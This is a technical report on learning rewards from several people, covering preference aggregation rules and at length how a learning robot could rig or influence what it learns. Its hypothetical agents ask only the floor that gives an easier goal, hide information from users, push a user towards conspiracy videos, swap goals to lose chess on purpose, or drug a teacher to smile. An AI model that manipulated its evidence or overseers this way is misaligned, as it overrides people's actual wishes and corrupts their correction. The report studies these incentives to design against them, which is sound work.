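IRL algorithms produce what looks like a common reward even when people don't share one. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to one robot that serves several people with different reward functions. They show that if the robot fits one noisily rational model to everyone's demonstrations, the fitted policy's feature counts equal the group's average counts, however much people disagree.

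The pooled estimate summarises average behaviour, which can differ from average wishes. Suppose one resident prefers quiet delivery to fast delivery by 4 units of reward, and three prefer fast delivery by 1 unit each, all with σ = 1. The first picks quiet 98% of the time and the others 27%. Together they pick quiet 45% of the time, so the pooled estimate slightly favours fast. Yet the average of the four reward functions favours quiet by 0.25. The pooled estimate understates the first resident's strong preference because nobody can pick quiet more than 100% of the time.

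Partial pooling can favour either quiet or fast, depending on λ, the strength of the pull towards the average. In Gleave and Habryka's method, the group mean θ̄ favours quiet when λ = 0 and fast when λ is very large. Engineers would normally set λ to make the estimates accurate, but if the robot acts on θ̄, λ also helps determine whose wishes the robot follows.

### Why top choices are not enough

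Some data don't support any sensible combination. Suppose two people get these utilities, or rewards, from options A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the highest sum, but if both people always take their favourite, neither demonstrates it. If both people's utility for B were 0.1 instead, they would behave exactly the same, but B would have the lowest sum, 0.2. A robot that sees only top choices can't distinguish the two cases, so it will choose wrongly in at least one of them.

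The first person's mistakes reveal how much they like each option. If they are noisily rational with σ = 0.1, they pick A 88% of the time, B 12% and C 0.2%, which shows that B is a close second. To use this, the robot has to know σ and keep a separate record of each person's choices. It could also ask people to compare or rank the options, which would reveal that the first person prefers B to C, but not by how much.

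### Rankings and hidden context

Rankings still don't settle how to combine people's preferences. Suppose three people value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and two people value them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Borda count, a voting rule, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The table compares it with four other rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
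| Number of first choices | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Borda points | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Sum of utilities | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | B |
| Median utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A |

Everyone is nearly as happy with B as with their favourite, but a second place earns one point however close it is to first. Borda count doesn't always choose the majority's favourite either. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people put blue first.

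Borda count matters here because a standard learning method implements it without anyone choosing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study reward functions fitted to pairwise comparisons, the usual first step in training chatbots on human feedback. The fit uses the noisily rational model with two options and σ = 1. They call anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward function "hidden context". When a company pools answers from many people, each person's identity is hidden context.

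Their main theorem is that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count. Much as in feature matching, the model's predicted number of wins for each option equals the actual number at the best fit, apart from a small correction if the engineer penalises large rewards. An option with more wins therefore needs a higher reward. In the five-person example, A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. They don't show that everybody likes B almost as much as their favourite.

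The learned order of the options can be wrong even when most people prefer the better option in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most people prefer the option with the higher average. But b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c. Without c, a would have the higher count. The reward the robot learns therefore depends on which options people had to compare.

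Under mild conditions, fitted rewards rank options in the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for each. This is close to the like-minded teachers model, but it is unlikely in a building where the people who want speed are the ones who mind noise least. No algorithm can recover average utility from error-free comparisons alone, because they show which option each person prefers but not by how much. If one person values quiet delivery 3 above fast and another values it 1 below, the average favours quiet. If the gaps are 1 above and 3 below, the average favours fast, even though both people give the same answers as before.

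Random errors in the answers reduce this problem, since a weak preference then shows up as a nearly even split. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility Borda count can lose, as the worst-case ratio between the best option's average and the chosen option's. For error-free rankings the ratio has no limit. For noisy comparisons it is at most

((β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β))²,

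where a larger β means that answers follow utilities more closely. The limit is about 1.17 at β = 1 and 25 at β = 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number. They tested this on chatbot comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The share of variation that the model could explain fell to 0.53 on the combined data, from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate parts, so it detected the disagreement. They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With this scoring, one version of the method scored the harmful response higher on 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% for ordinary training, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. When the same version scored responses by the average of the distribution, the figure was 32%, so the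 improvement came from caution about disagreement. Scoring by the bottom 1% is also a way of combining people's preferences, close to judging an option by whoever likes it least.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

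Fickinger and colleagues have their robot maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, and name the reward of the worst-off person as an alternative. The sum reflects how much people care, so maximising it would protect the three residents on floor A if fast delivery mattered enormously to them and the other seven hardly minded.

To use the sum, the robot needs everyone's utilities on one scale, and behaviour doesn't provide one. Suppose seven residents pick quiet delivery 73% of the time and three pick fast delivery 73% of the time. If σ = 1 for everyone, each resident prefers their usual option by 1, and quiet wins by 7 to 3. If the three who prefer fast delivery have σ = 3 and care three times as much, they still pick it 73% of the time, but fast wins by 9 to 7.

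Operators can get around this only by adopting a convention. They can assume the same σ for everyone, which gives more weight to people who choose carefully. They can also rescale utilities so that each person's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0, as in the five-person table. Someone who barely notices deliveries then counts as much as someone who can't sleep because of them. Either convention may be reasonable, but choosing one is a judgement about fairness, and operators can't find out which is correct by collecting more demonstrations.

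The worst-off rule chooses the option that gives the least satisfied person the most utility. It protects minorities, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists a version of it, MaxMin-RLHF, among recent proposals for training on diverse preferences. But it can greatly reduce total utility. It prefers an option worth 0.2 to each of five people over one worth 0.9 to four of them and 0.1 to the fifth, although the totals are 1 and 3.7. The rule is also harder to apply than maximising the sum in one respect, because it requires comparing people's utility levels. Adding 100 to one person's utility for every option doesn't affect which option has the highest sum, but it can change who counts as worst off.

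The median works best when the options lie along a line. Suppose five residents would set the robot's noise limit at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 90 decibels, and each dislikes a limit more the further it is from their own. The median is 40, and a majority prefers it to any other limit, higher or lower. The mean is 48, which four of the five find too loud. The median doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels, so it needs no common scale for comparing people's preferences, and the resident at 90 can't raise it by asking for 120. *Algorithmic Impact* describes the Median-of-MLEs, a learner built on medians to limit what people gain by misreporting. The drawback is that the median leaves out intensity even where it matters. In the five-person table, maximising the median utility selects A, which is worth nothing to two people.

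The delivery example in this report's first section uses majority rule, which also avoids comparing utilities. It gives the same answer as Borda count when there are two options, but may give no answer when there are three. If one person ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward function can represent this, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. With three options and rankings drawn at random, the chance of such a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of people grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows, but that can't hold for every short list of options.

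An operator who can't justify a common scale for comparing people's rewards is probably safer using a median or a majority vote than a sum whose scale came from a default setting. The drawback is that neither method gives extra weight to a few people who clearly have much more at stake. In that case, asking those people directly how much is at stake may be better than inferring it from their behaviour.

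### When people care about one another

So far each person's reward function has described what they want for themselves. But a resident may ask for quiet delivery because of a neighbour's baby. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the reward that person i acts on as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (cᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is the person's own "intrinsic" reward, the sum runs over the other n − 1 people in the group, and cᵢ is the person's altruism. At cᵢ = 0 people consider only themselves, at 1 they value the others' average welfare as much as their own, and below 0 they want the others to do badly.

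The distinction can change which option has the higher total. Suppose one resident would personally gain 3 from fast delivery and a neighbour would gain 2 from quiet. Fast has the higher total, by 1. If the first resident has an altruism of 1, they act as though fast were better by only 3 − 2 = 1, while the neighbour, who is selfish, acts as though quiet were better by 2. A robot that adds up these two rewards chooses quiet, because it has counted the neighbour's gain twice. Counting the first resident's concern for the neighbour gives considerate people less say over their own deliveries than selfish people have, though one could argue that this concern is also a real preference and ought to count.

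Behaviour in a single group usually can't separate people's altruism from their intrinsic rewards. Even if the robot knows everyone's altruism, many intrinsic rewards fit the same behaviour, as in ordinary IRL. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each person in two groups can solve the problem. A person's own interests stay the same in both groups, but the other people's interests they take into account change. Adjusting somebody's intrinsic reward might hide an error in the altruism estimate in one group, but the same adjustment won't fit the other. If the two groups lead to sufficiently different situations, the robot can identify altruism exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra person is enough to form the groups. For example, three people make three pairs, and each person appears in two.

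The theorem assumes that people are noisily rational given how the others behave, and that the robot knows the amount of noise. The researchers' preferred algorithm doesn't need either assumption. It infers which policies people are probably following, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. In random three-player games with the same total amount of data, its error on altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with several, on a scale where 1 is random guessing. A second algorithm, whose model of behaviour matched the simulated players, improved less, from 0.059 to 0.040. Its results were less reliable in four-player games.

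The researchers also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked each shift. They used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the partners behaved almost as they would have with the true rewards. An earlier algorithm learned from only one pair, so it could mistake a cook's spite for a personal preference. Its partners didn't help the cook more when set to be more altruistic, and sometimes helped less.

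These were simulated agents who knew one another's intrinsic rewards and were equally altruistic towards everyone. Real neighbours often misjudge what others want and are kinder to some people than to others. Somebody also has to observe people in different company, which is easy with work shifts but harder in a building where people have the same neighbours for years.

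## Checking whether the robot can steer what it learns

A majority, a median or a sum gives the robot a single function to maximise, but the robot still has to learn what the residents want. If it acts while it is learning, its actions may determine what it learns. Operators can check for this before they switch the robot on by listing the ways its actions could affect the evidence, then working out whether the learning process lets it gain from doing so.

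### Four routes from the robot's actions to the evidence

One way a robot can steer what it learns is by choosing whom to watch or ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that makes this choice. At each step it either acts, earning a reward it can't see, or asks one of several teachers which of two items is better. The teachers differ in reliability. In an example about recommending research papers, one professor answers at random and another almost never makes a mistake. The choice is benign here because all the teachers share one reward function and the learner's payoff is the true value of that function, so a misleading answer can only lower its payoff. The model doesn't cover teachers with different values. In a building where the floors disagree, the robot can determine the answer by choosing whom to ask. Partial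 pooling has the same weakness, since a robot that mostly watches residents who like speed will also overestimate how much the others like it.

The robot can also change the situations in which people act. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) describe a learner that locks and unlocks doors in a maze while a person walks to a target only the person knows. When they applied Bayesian IRL to the person's path in three different mazes, the estimated rewards differed, although the target was in the same corner each time. A learner can choose mazes that reveal more about the target, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats designing such environments as a way of asking questions. But a learner can also use this control badly. For example, if a delivery robot blocks the lift every morning,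 it will see residents choose deliveries that suit a building without a lift.

People can correct the robot only if they see what it does and can respond. A delivery robot that takes the absence of complaints as approval can avoid complaints by delivering when the complaints desk is closed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant with the same payoff as the person it helps may gain by hiding things from her. It may do so to pass on something it knows privately, to learn her preferences from how she then chooses, or because her decisions are irrational. The incentive to hide things to learn her preferences arises when she looks only at immediate rewards, and it disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers. In the paper's experiments, hiding things also destroyed useful information, and the more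 the assistant knew privately, the more incentive it had to hide things.

A robot might avoid learning what people want if it expects an answer that is harder to score on. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the work of Armstrong and colleagues, illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one truthful and one a liar. A robot has to find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a guard at random and accept the answer, or it could first work out which guard is truthful and ask only that one. The second procedure is easier for the robot to manipulate. Suppose the robot is almost sure which guard is truthful, expects the answer "cake", and would find "death" much easier to score on. It then does better by leaving before it asks, or by forcing the guard to say "death". The random procedure counts as proper learning, even though the robot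 learns from the liar half the time.

The last way a robot can steer what it learns is by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first values a conspiracy video at −100, but after seeing one he values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gains by converting him whenever it has more than two steps, since three videos total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system would then have correctly learned preferences that it caused.

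### Tracing a route in a causal influence diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to look for such routes on paper. A causal influence diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities that the agent maximises, and the rest describe the world. For a delivery robot that judges itself by the reward it has learned, the diagram contains the chain

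floor asked → answers → learned reward → score.

The robot also decides how to deliver. The theorems cover only one decision, but we can replace the later delivery decision with a fixed rule, such as delivering in whichever way scores best under the learned reward.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a means of raising its utility. The test uses a hypothetical case in which the agent's decision stays as it is, but X takes the value it would have had under another decision d. Write U for the agent's utility and U(X_d) for its utility in the hypothetical case. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a d for which

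E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes before it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. In their own example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing the opinions, perhaps by making the user more emotional and so easier to predict.

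For the delivery robot, both the answers and the learned reward lie on such a path. An incentive on the answers is unavoidable, since a robot that gained nothing from answers would have no reason to ask. An incentive on the learned reward is more worrying because the robot can then raise its score by changing the standard it is scored on. Suppose we redraw the diagram so that the score depends on what the residents actually want:

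floor asked → answers → delivery → score ← residents' wishes.

There is now no path from the robot's choice of which floor to ask to the residents' wishes, so the robot can gain only by finding out what those wishes are. It would score more if everyone happened to want speed, but it can't bring that about. An earlier definition of incentives counted cases like this, where the robot would benefit from a change it can't cause. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected that definition. If the robot can change what residents want, as Bob's recommender can, we have to add an arrow from its actions to their wishes, and the robot again has an incentive to distort what it learns.

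*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives another example, a forum program that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the program has an incentive to give users the password while nominally asking for it. The diagram would show an arrow from the program to the users' knowledge, which it is supposed to check.

The path test has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists in a particular system or how strong it is. The test also requires knowing the causal relations, and an operator who leaves out an arrow will get a falsely reassuring result. Relations that change over time are hard to draw. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same graphical test applies to intention, so an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that its decision has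 no path to. The diagram is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

To find out whether the robot really gains, we need probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues write μ for a possible world, meaning a complete account of how the surroundings respond to the robot, and ξ for the robot's prior probabilities over worlds. The learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability of reward function R after the complete history h. The robot's score is the reward of its history under whichever function it ends up with, so a policy π has the value

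V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The history appears twice after the second sum, once as what the robot is scored on and once as evidence for which reward function to use. A policy can therefore raise V by doing well on a reward function or by making an easier one more likely.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on which world the robot is in. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities over reward functions to each world, such that for every R and every h,

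P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The robot's actions can help it discover μ, but they have no effect on η.

A learning process is unriggable if the robot can't shift its expected result. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R be the average reward function after history h. For example, if fast and quiet are equally likely to be the common reward, the average function gives 5 for fast delivery and 0.5 for quiet delivery. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history h_m, the sum

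Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever the robot does, it expects its probabilities over worlds after seeing the evidence to equal, on average, its current ones. So if η is fixed, the robot can't change the expected reward function either. The 2020 post about the two guards calls this conservation of expected evidence.

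A robot can still learn when its learning process is unriggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a tossed coin that determines the robot's reward function. If the robot looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one of two functions, each with probability 1/2. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50–50. The expected result is the same, but the robot knows more if it looks. If the robot can turn the coin over to show heads, it can choose its own reward function, so the process is riggable.

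In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any patient. An unriggable one resembles a treatment whose average effect is zero, though it may help some patients and harm others.

### One rule under three priors

Whether a process is riggable depends on the robot's beliefs as well as on its learning rule. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the child who asks either the mother or the father for career advice. The parent says "banker" or "doctor", and the child permanently adopts that career's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asked. The learning rule stays the same, and only the child's prior changes.

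| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Value of asking mother | Value of asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, on either career with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers have probability 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother certainly says "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | riggable |

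Under the first prior, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. Under the third prior, the child already knows what each parent will say, so it learns nothing by asking. Its choice of which parent to ask determines its career, and it asks the mother because her answer is worth 10.

In the middle case, the expected result is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. Now suppose it were also uninfluenceable, and consider the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this world is still possible and the child is certain of the banker function, so η must assign that function probability 1 in this world. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning requires η to assign probability 1 to the doctor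 function. η cannot meet both requirements, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

The child has no incentive to prefer either parent under the middle prior, yet in two of the four worlds its choice of parent decides its career. An operator should therefore run the test with the robot's own prior to find out what the robot will try to do, but has to look at each world separately to find out whether the result depends on the robot's choices.

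### The delivery robot asks floor A

The delivery robot can now choose a floor. All three residents of floor A want fast delivery in both worlds, while the seven on floor B want fast delivery in the agreement world and quiet delivery in the split world. Suppose the robot treats each option's share of the answers as the probability that this option is the common reward. This is a natural rule for a programmer who thinks of the answers as a poll.

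| Floor asked | In the agreement world | In the split world | Score the robot expects | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hears "fast", delivers fast | hears "fast", delivers fast | 10 | 5 |
| B | hears "fast", delivers fast | hears "quiet", delivers quiet | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the robot asks floor A, every answer is "fast", so it becomes certain that fast is the common reward and expects 10. If it asks floor B, it expects 10 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 5.5, so it asks floor A. But the majority wants fast delivery in only one of the two worlds, so the true payoff is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The residents of floor B lose out. Even though every answer the robot collected was honest, in the split world seven of the ten people in the building want quiet and get noise.

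The process is riggable because the expected reward function is pure "fast" after asking floor A and an equal mix after asking floor B. It also meets Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive. If the robot asked floor A but ended up with the reward it would have learned from floor B, the expected score would fall from 10 to 5.5.

The robot knew in advance that people on floor A would answer "fast" in either world, so the share rule is wrong to count their answers as evidence of which world it was in. The rule would fail even if the robot could ask everyone. In the split world, three of ten answers would be "fast", and the robot would compare 0.3 × 10 = 3 for fast delivery with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for quiet delivery. It would deliver fast against a clear majority, because the rule treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about a single answer.

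Different payoffs can hide the fault. If both kinds of delivery were worth 10 when the majority wanted them, the robot would expect 10 from either floor and have no reason to favour floor B, even though asking floor B would actually be worth 10 and asking floor A only 5. If fast were worth 1 and quiet 10, the robot would expect 1 from floor A and 5.5 from floor B, and would correctly ask floor B. The learning process is riggable in all of these cases, so a trial in which the robot behaves well may show only that the easier goal happened to be the right one.

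### Why unriggable is not enough

A robot that can't push the expected result in any direction may still be able to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program may swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the program is rewarded when its own side loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap and then deliberately loses.

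Unriggability fixes only how often each goal comes up on average. The program can still influence which goal comes up in which situation, and it gains by matching each situation with the goal that is easier to achieve there.

An unriggable but influenceable process can also easily become riggable when the agent's beliefs change. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post from 2021, returns to the child whose parents might give any pair of answers. The process is unriggable only because the child considers the two kinds of disagreement equally likely. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 0.8 but gives no information about the father's answer. Asking her now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child has a reason to choose her.

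A larger population makes this balance harder to keep. If the robot believes whichever resident it asks, its learning process is unriggable only if it thinks all ten are equally likely to say "fast" and nothing it could notice along the way would change that. Seeing a pram outside one door on floor B would be enough to make its estimates unequal. Uninfluenceable processes don't have this problem. If both parents' answers come from one earlier conversation between them, a diary that mentions the conversation changes the child's expectations about both parents equally.

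Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that matches it in what the robot expects to observe after each history and action, and in the average reward function after each complete history. The uninfluenceable process may use a different set of worlds and a different prior over them. Since V depends on the learning process only through the average reward function, the same policies are optimal for both processes.

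The 2021 post illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The example needs only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost could hold, and the child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before. The reward now depends on a fact about the world, though a different one, namely the ghost's opinion.

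Armstrong and colleagues also build an uninfluenceable counterpart that keeps the four original worlds. In it, η assigns the following reward functions, where B is the banker function and D is the doctor function.

| Mother says | Father says | Reward function | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | (3/2)B − (1/2)D | 14.5 |
| banker | doctor | (1/2)B + (1/2)D | 5.5 |
| doctor | banker | (1/2)B + (1/2)D | 5.5 |
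| doctor | doctor | (3/2)D − (1/2)B | −3.5 |

If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the first two worlds are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is exactly B, worth 10. The arithmetic works for the other answers too. But if both parents recommend medicine, the child's reward function now includes a penalty for banking, which neither parent suggested adding.

The theorem is therefore less reassuring than its short form, "unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable", might suggest. It also applies to the chess program, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which it is still optimal for the program to swap the goals and lose on purpose. One can build this process by including worlds in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the program swaps, though *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the construction may need "impossible"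 environments. An operator who wants the stronger condition to provide protection has to check that η links sensible worlds to sensible reward functions.

A commenter on that post raised a more basic objection. Suppose a robot's reward function is always the number of times its teacher smiles. Nothing the robot does can change this function, so the learning process is unriggable and also meets the definition of uninfluenceable. But the robot still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Both conditions concern how the robot learns its reward function, so a robot that meets them may still gain by manipulating the people the function describes.

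### Giving up reward under every candidate goal

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the robot might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues return to the third prior, under which the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". They then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions.

| Parent asked | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Score the child counts |
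|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother under either function. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares a reward of 9 for asking her under the banker function with a reward of 1 for asking the father under the doctor function.

In the paper's terms, the child sacrifices reward with certainty. A policy does this at some point in a history if there is another policy whose possible complete histories from that point all score higher than any the first policy could produce, under every reward function the learning process could ever select. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the value of an unriggable process never does this.

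Riggable processes don't always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, since both parents give the same score under each function. The theorem says that a learning process ρ is riggable if and only if there is an affine relabelling σ of the reward functions such that the policy that maximises the value of the relabelled process sacrifices reward with certainty. The paper defines σ as an injective map from reward functions to reward functions that satisfies

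σ((1 − q)R + qR′) = (1 − q)σ(R) + qσ(R′)

for all reward functions R and R′ and every real number q. Injective means that different functions stay different. The relabelled process, written σ∘ρ, gives σ(R) the probability that ρ gave to R, so the evidence works as before and only the goals change.

The penalty for asking the mother is one such relabelling. It subtracts the same amount from every reward function on the histories where the child asks her, which preserves weighted averages and never makes two different functions identical. The same method works on the delivery robot if asking floor A loses it 1 point, say because it has to wait for the lift. The robot still prefers floor A, since 9 is more than 5.5, and it then delivers fast. Asking floor B and delivering fast regardless of the answers would score 1 point more, whether the common reward were fast or quiet. Any penalty below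 4.5 points has this effect.

The general proof starts from the latest point at which the robot can still shift the expected result. At that point, two actions a and a′ lead to different average reward functions. The proof then uses a σ for which a scores exactly 1 less than a′ under every relabelled function. However, a scores 1 under the function the robot expects after taking a, while a′ scores 0 under the function it expects after taking a′. All other actions score 0. The robot therefore picks a, even though a is worse than a′ under every function it might learn.

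This argument has a small gap. The proof maps all the reward functions into a family whose members differ in only one number, so σ can't be injective if there are, say, three unrelated candidates. With finitely many candidates, adding a small multiple of the original reward function to each relabelled one should close the gap, because the proof's inequalities are strict and still hold after small changes.

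The theorem means that an operator can't rely on reward maximisation to keep a robot with a riggable learning process from distorting the evidence. Whether the robot does so depends on details of the payoffs, such as how much reward it loses by waiting for a lift. The theorem doesn't imply that such a robot will waste reward in practice, because the relabelling that exposes the problem may use goals nobody would program.

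Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while the robot is running will be riggable. If a resident can change the robot's goal by speaking to it, the robot may gain by influencing what the resident says. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle much of it in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

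## Making the learned reward independent of the robot's actions

An operator can repair a riggable learning process in several ways. The robot can treat the common reward as a fact about people and learn it with Bayes' rule. The operator can let a schedule or a lottery decide whom the robot observes. The robot can aim for what people would have asked for under a default policy, a course of action that the operator fixes in advance. Each repair removes the delivery robot's reason to seek out floor A's answers, but each depends on something the operator may get wrong.

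### The common reward as a fact about people

The Bayesian repair updates the robot's probabilities over reward functions as Bayesian IRL does. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. To compute them, the robot needs the likelihood of every observation under each candidate reward function. This likelihood is the probability of the observation, given the robot's own actions, if that candidate were the common reward.

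A robot that does this can't expect to move its probabilities in a direction of its choosing. Write P(R) for the prior probability that R is the common reward, and P(h | R, π) for the probability of history h if R is the common reward and the robot follows policy π. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | h) = P(R) P(h | R, π) / P(h | π).

The average posterior over all the histories that π could produce is therefore

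Σ_h P(h | π) P(R | h) = P(R) Σ_h P(h | R, π) = P(R),

because the probabilities of all histories sum to 1. The policy has dropped out, so the average posterior equals the prior whatever the robot does. The proof needs the common reward to be something the robot can't change, since otherwise P(R) would itself depend on π. It also works from any point partway through a history, with the current posterior in place of the prior. A sequence like this, in which the best forecast of the next value is the current one, is a martingale. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the average reward function of any unriggable process is one too.

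In the delivery example, floor A's answers now have no effect on the posterior. All three residents there want speed in both worlds, so the answer "fast" has a likelihood of 1 in each and the posterior stays at 1/2.

| Floor asked | Answer | Posterior for fast | Best delivery | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "fast" (always) | 1/2 | fast | 5 |
| B | "fast" (half the time) | 1 | fast | 10 |
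| B | "quiet" (half the time) | 0 | quiet | 1 |

Asking floor A is worth 5 and asking floor B is worth 5.5 on average, so the robot asks floor B. These are the true expected payoffs, whereas under the share rule the robot expected 10 from floor A.

The difference of 0.5 is the value of the information. In the split world, which has probability 1/2, the information lets the robot earn 1 for quiet delivery instead of 0 for fast delivery. If the trip to floor B reduced the robot's reward by more than 0.5, the robot would deliver fast without asking anyone, and in the split world seven residents would get noise. The robot wouldn't have distorted what it learned, since it would still give each option a probability of 1/2, but the payoffs would have discouraged it from finding out more. An operator who objects should change the payoffs rather than the learning rule, which is working correctly.

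The likelihoods also have to account for how each observation reached the robot. Suppose the robot learns from residents it meets in the corridor. Those who want speed come out to collect their parcels and meet it 90% of the time, while those who want quiet usually stay in and meet it 30% of the time. In the split world, it meets an average of 2.7 of the three people who want speed and 2.1 of the seven who want quiet, so most of the people it meets want speed. A robot that knows the two meeting rates can divide the average counts by them to recover the 3 and the 7. Likewise, if it delivers when the complaints desk is closed, it should expect silence whether residents are content or furious, so it learns nothing from the silence.

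### Choosing whom to ask

Active teacher selection, the method of Freedman and colleagues, is a Bayesian learner that chooses when to query a teacher and which teacher to query. It keeps probabilities over each item's value and over which items each action tends to produce. Before each step, it simulates possible futures and compares the value of acting now with the value of querying a particular teacher first.

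The researchers tested active selection on 20 versions of their paper-recommendation problem, running each version 25 times for 1,000 steps. The comparison methods mixed recommendations with questions to one fixed professor for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then stopped learning. Active selection earned more discounted reward and ended with more accurate estimates, although it asked less often at the start.

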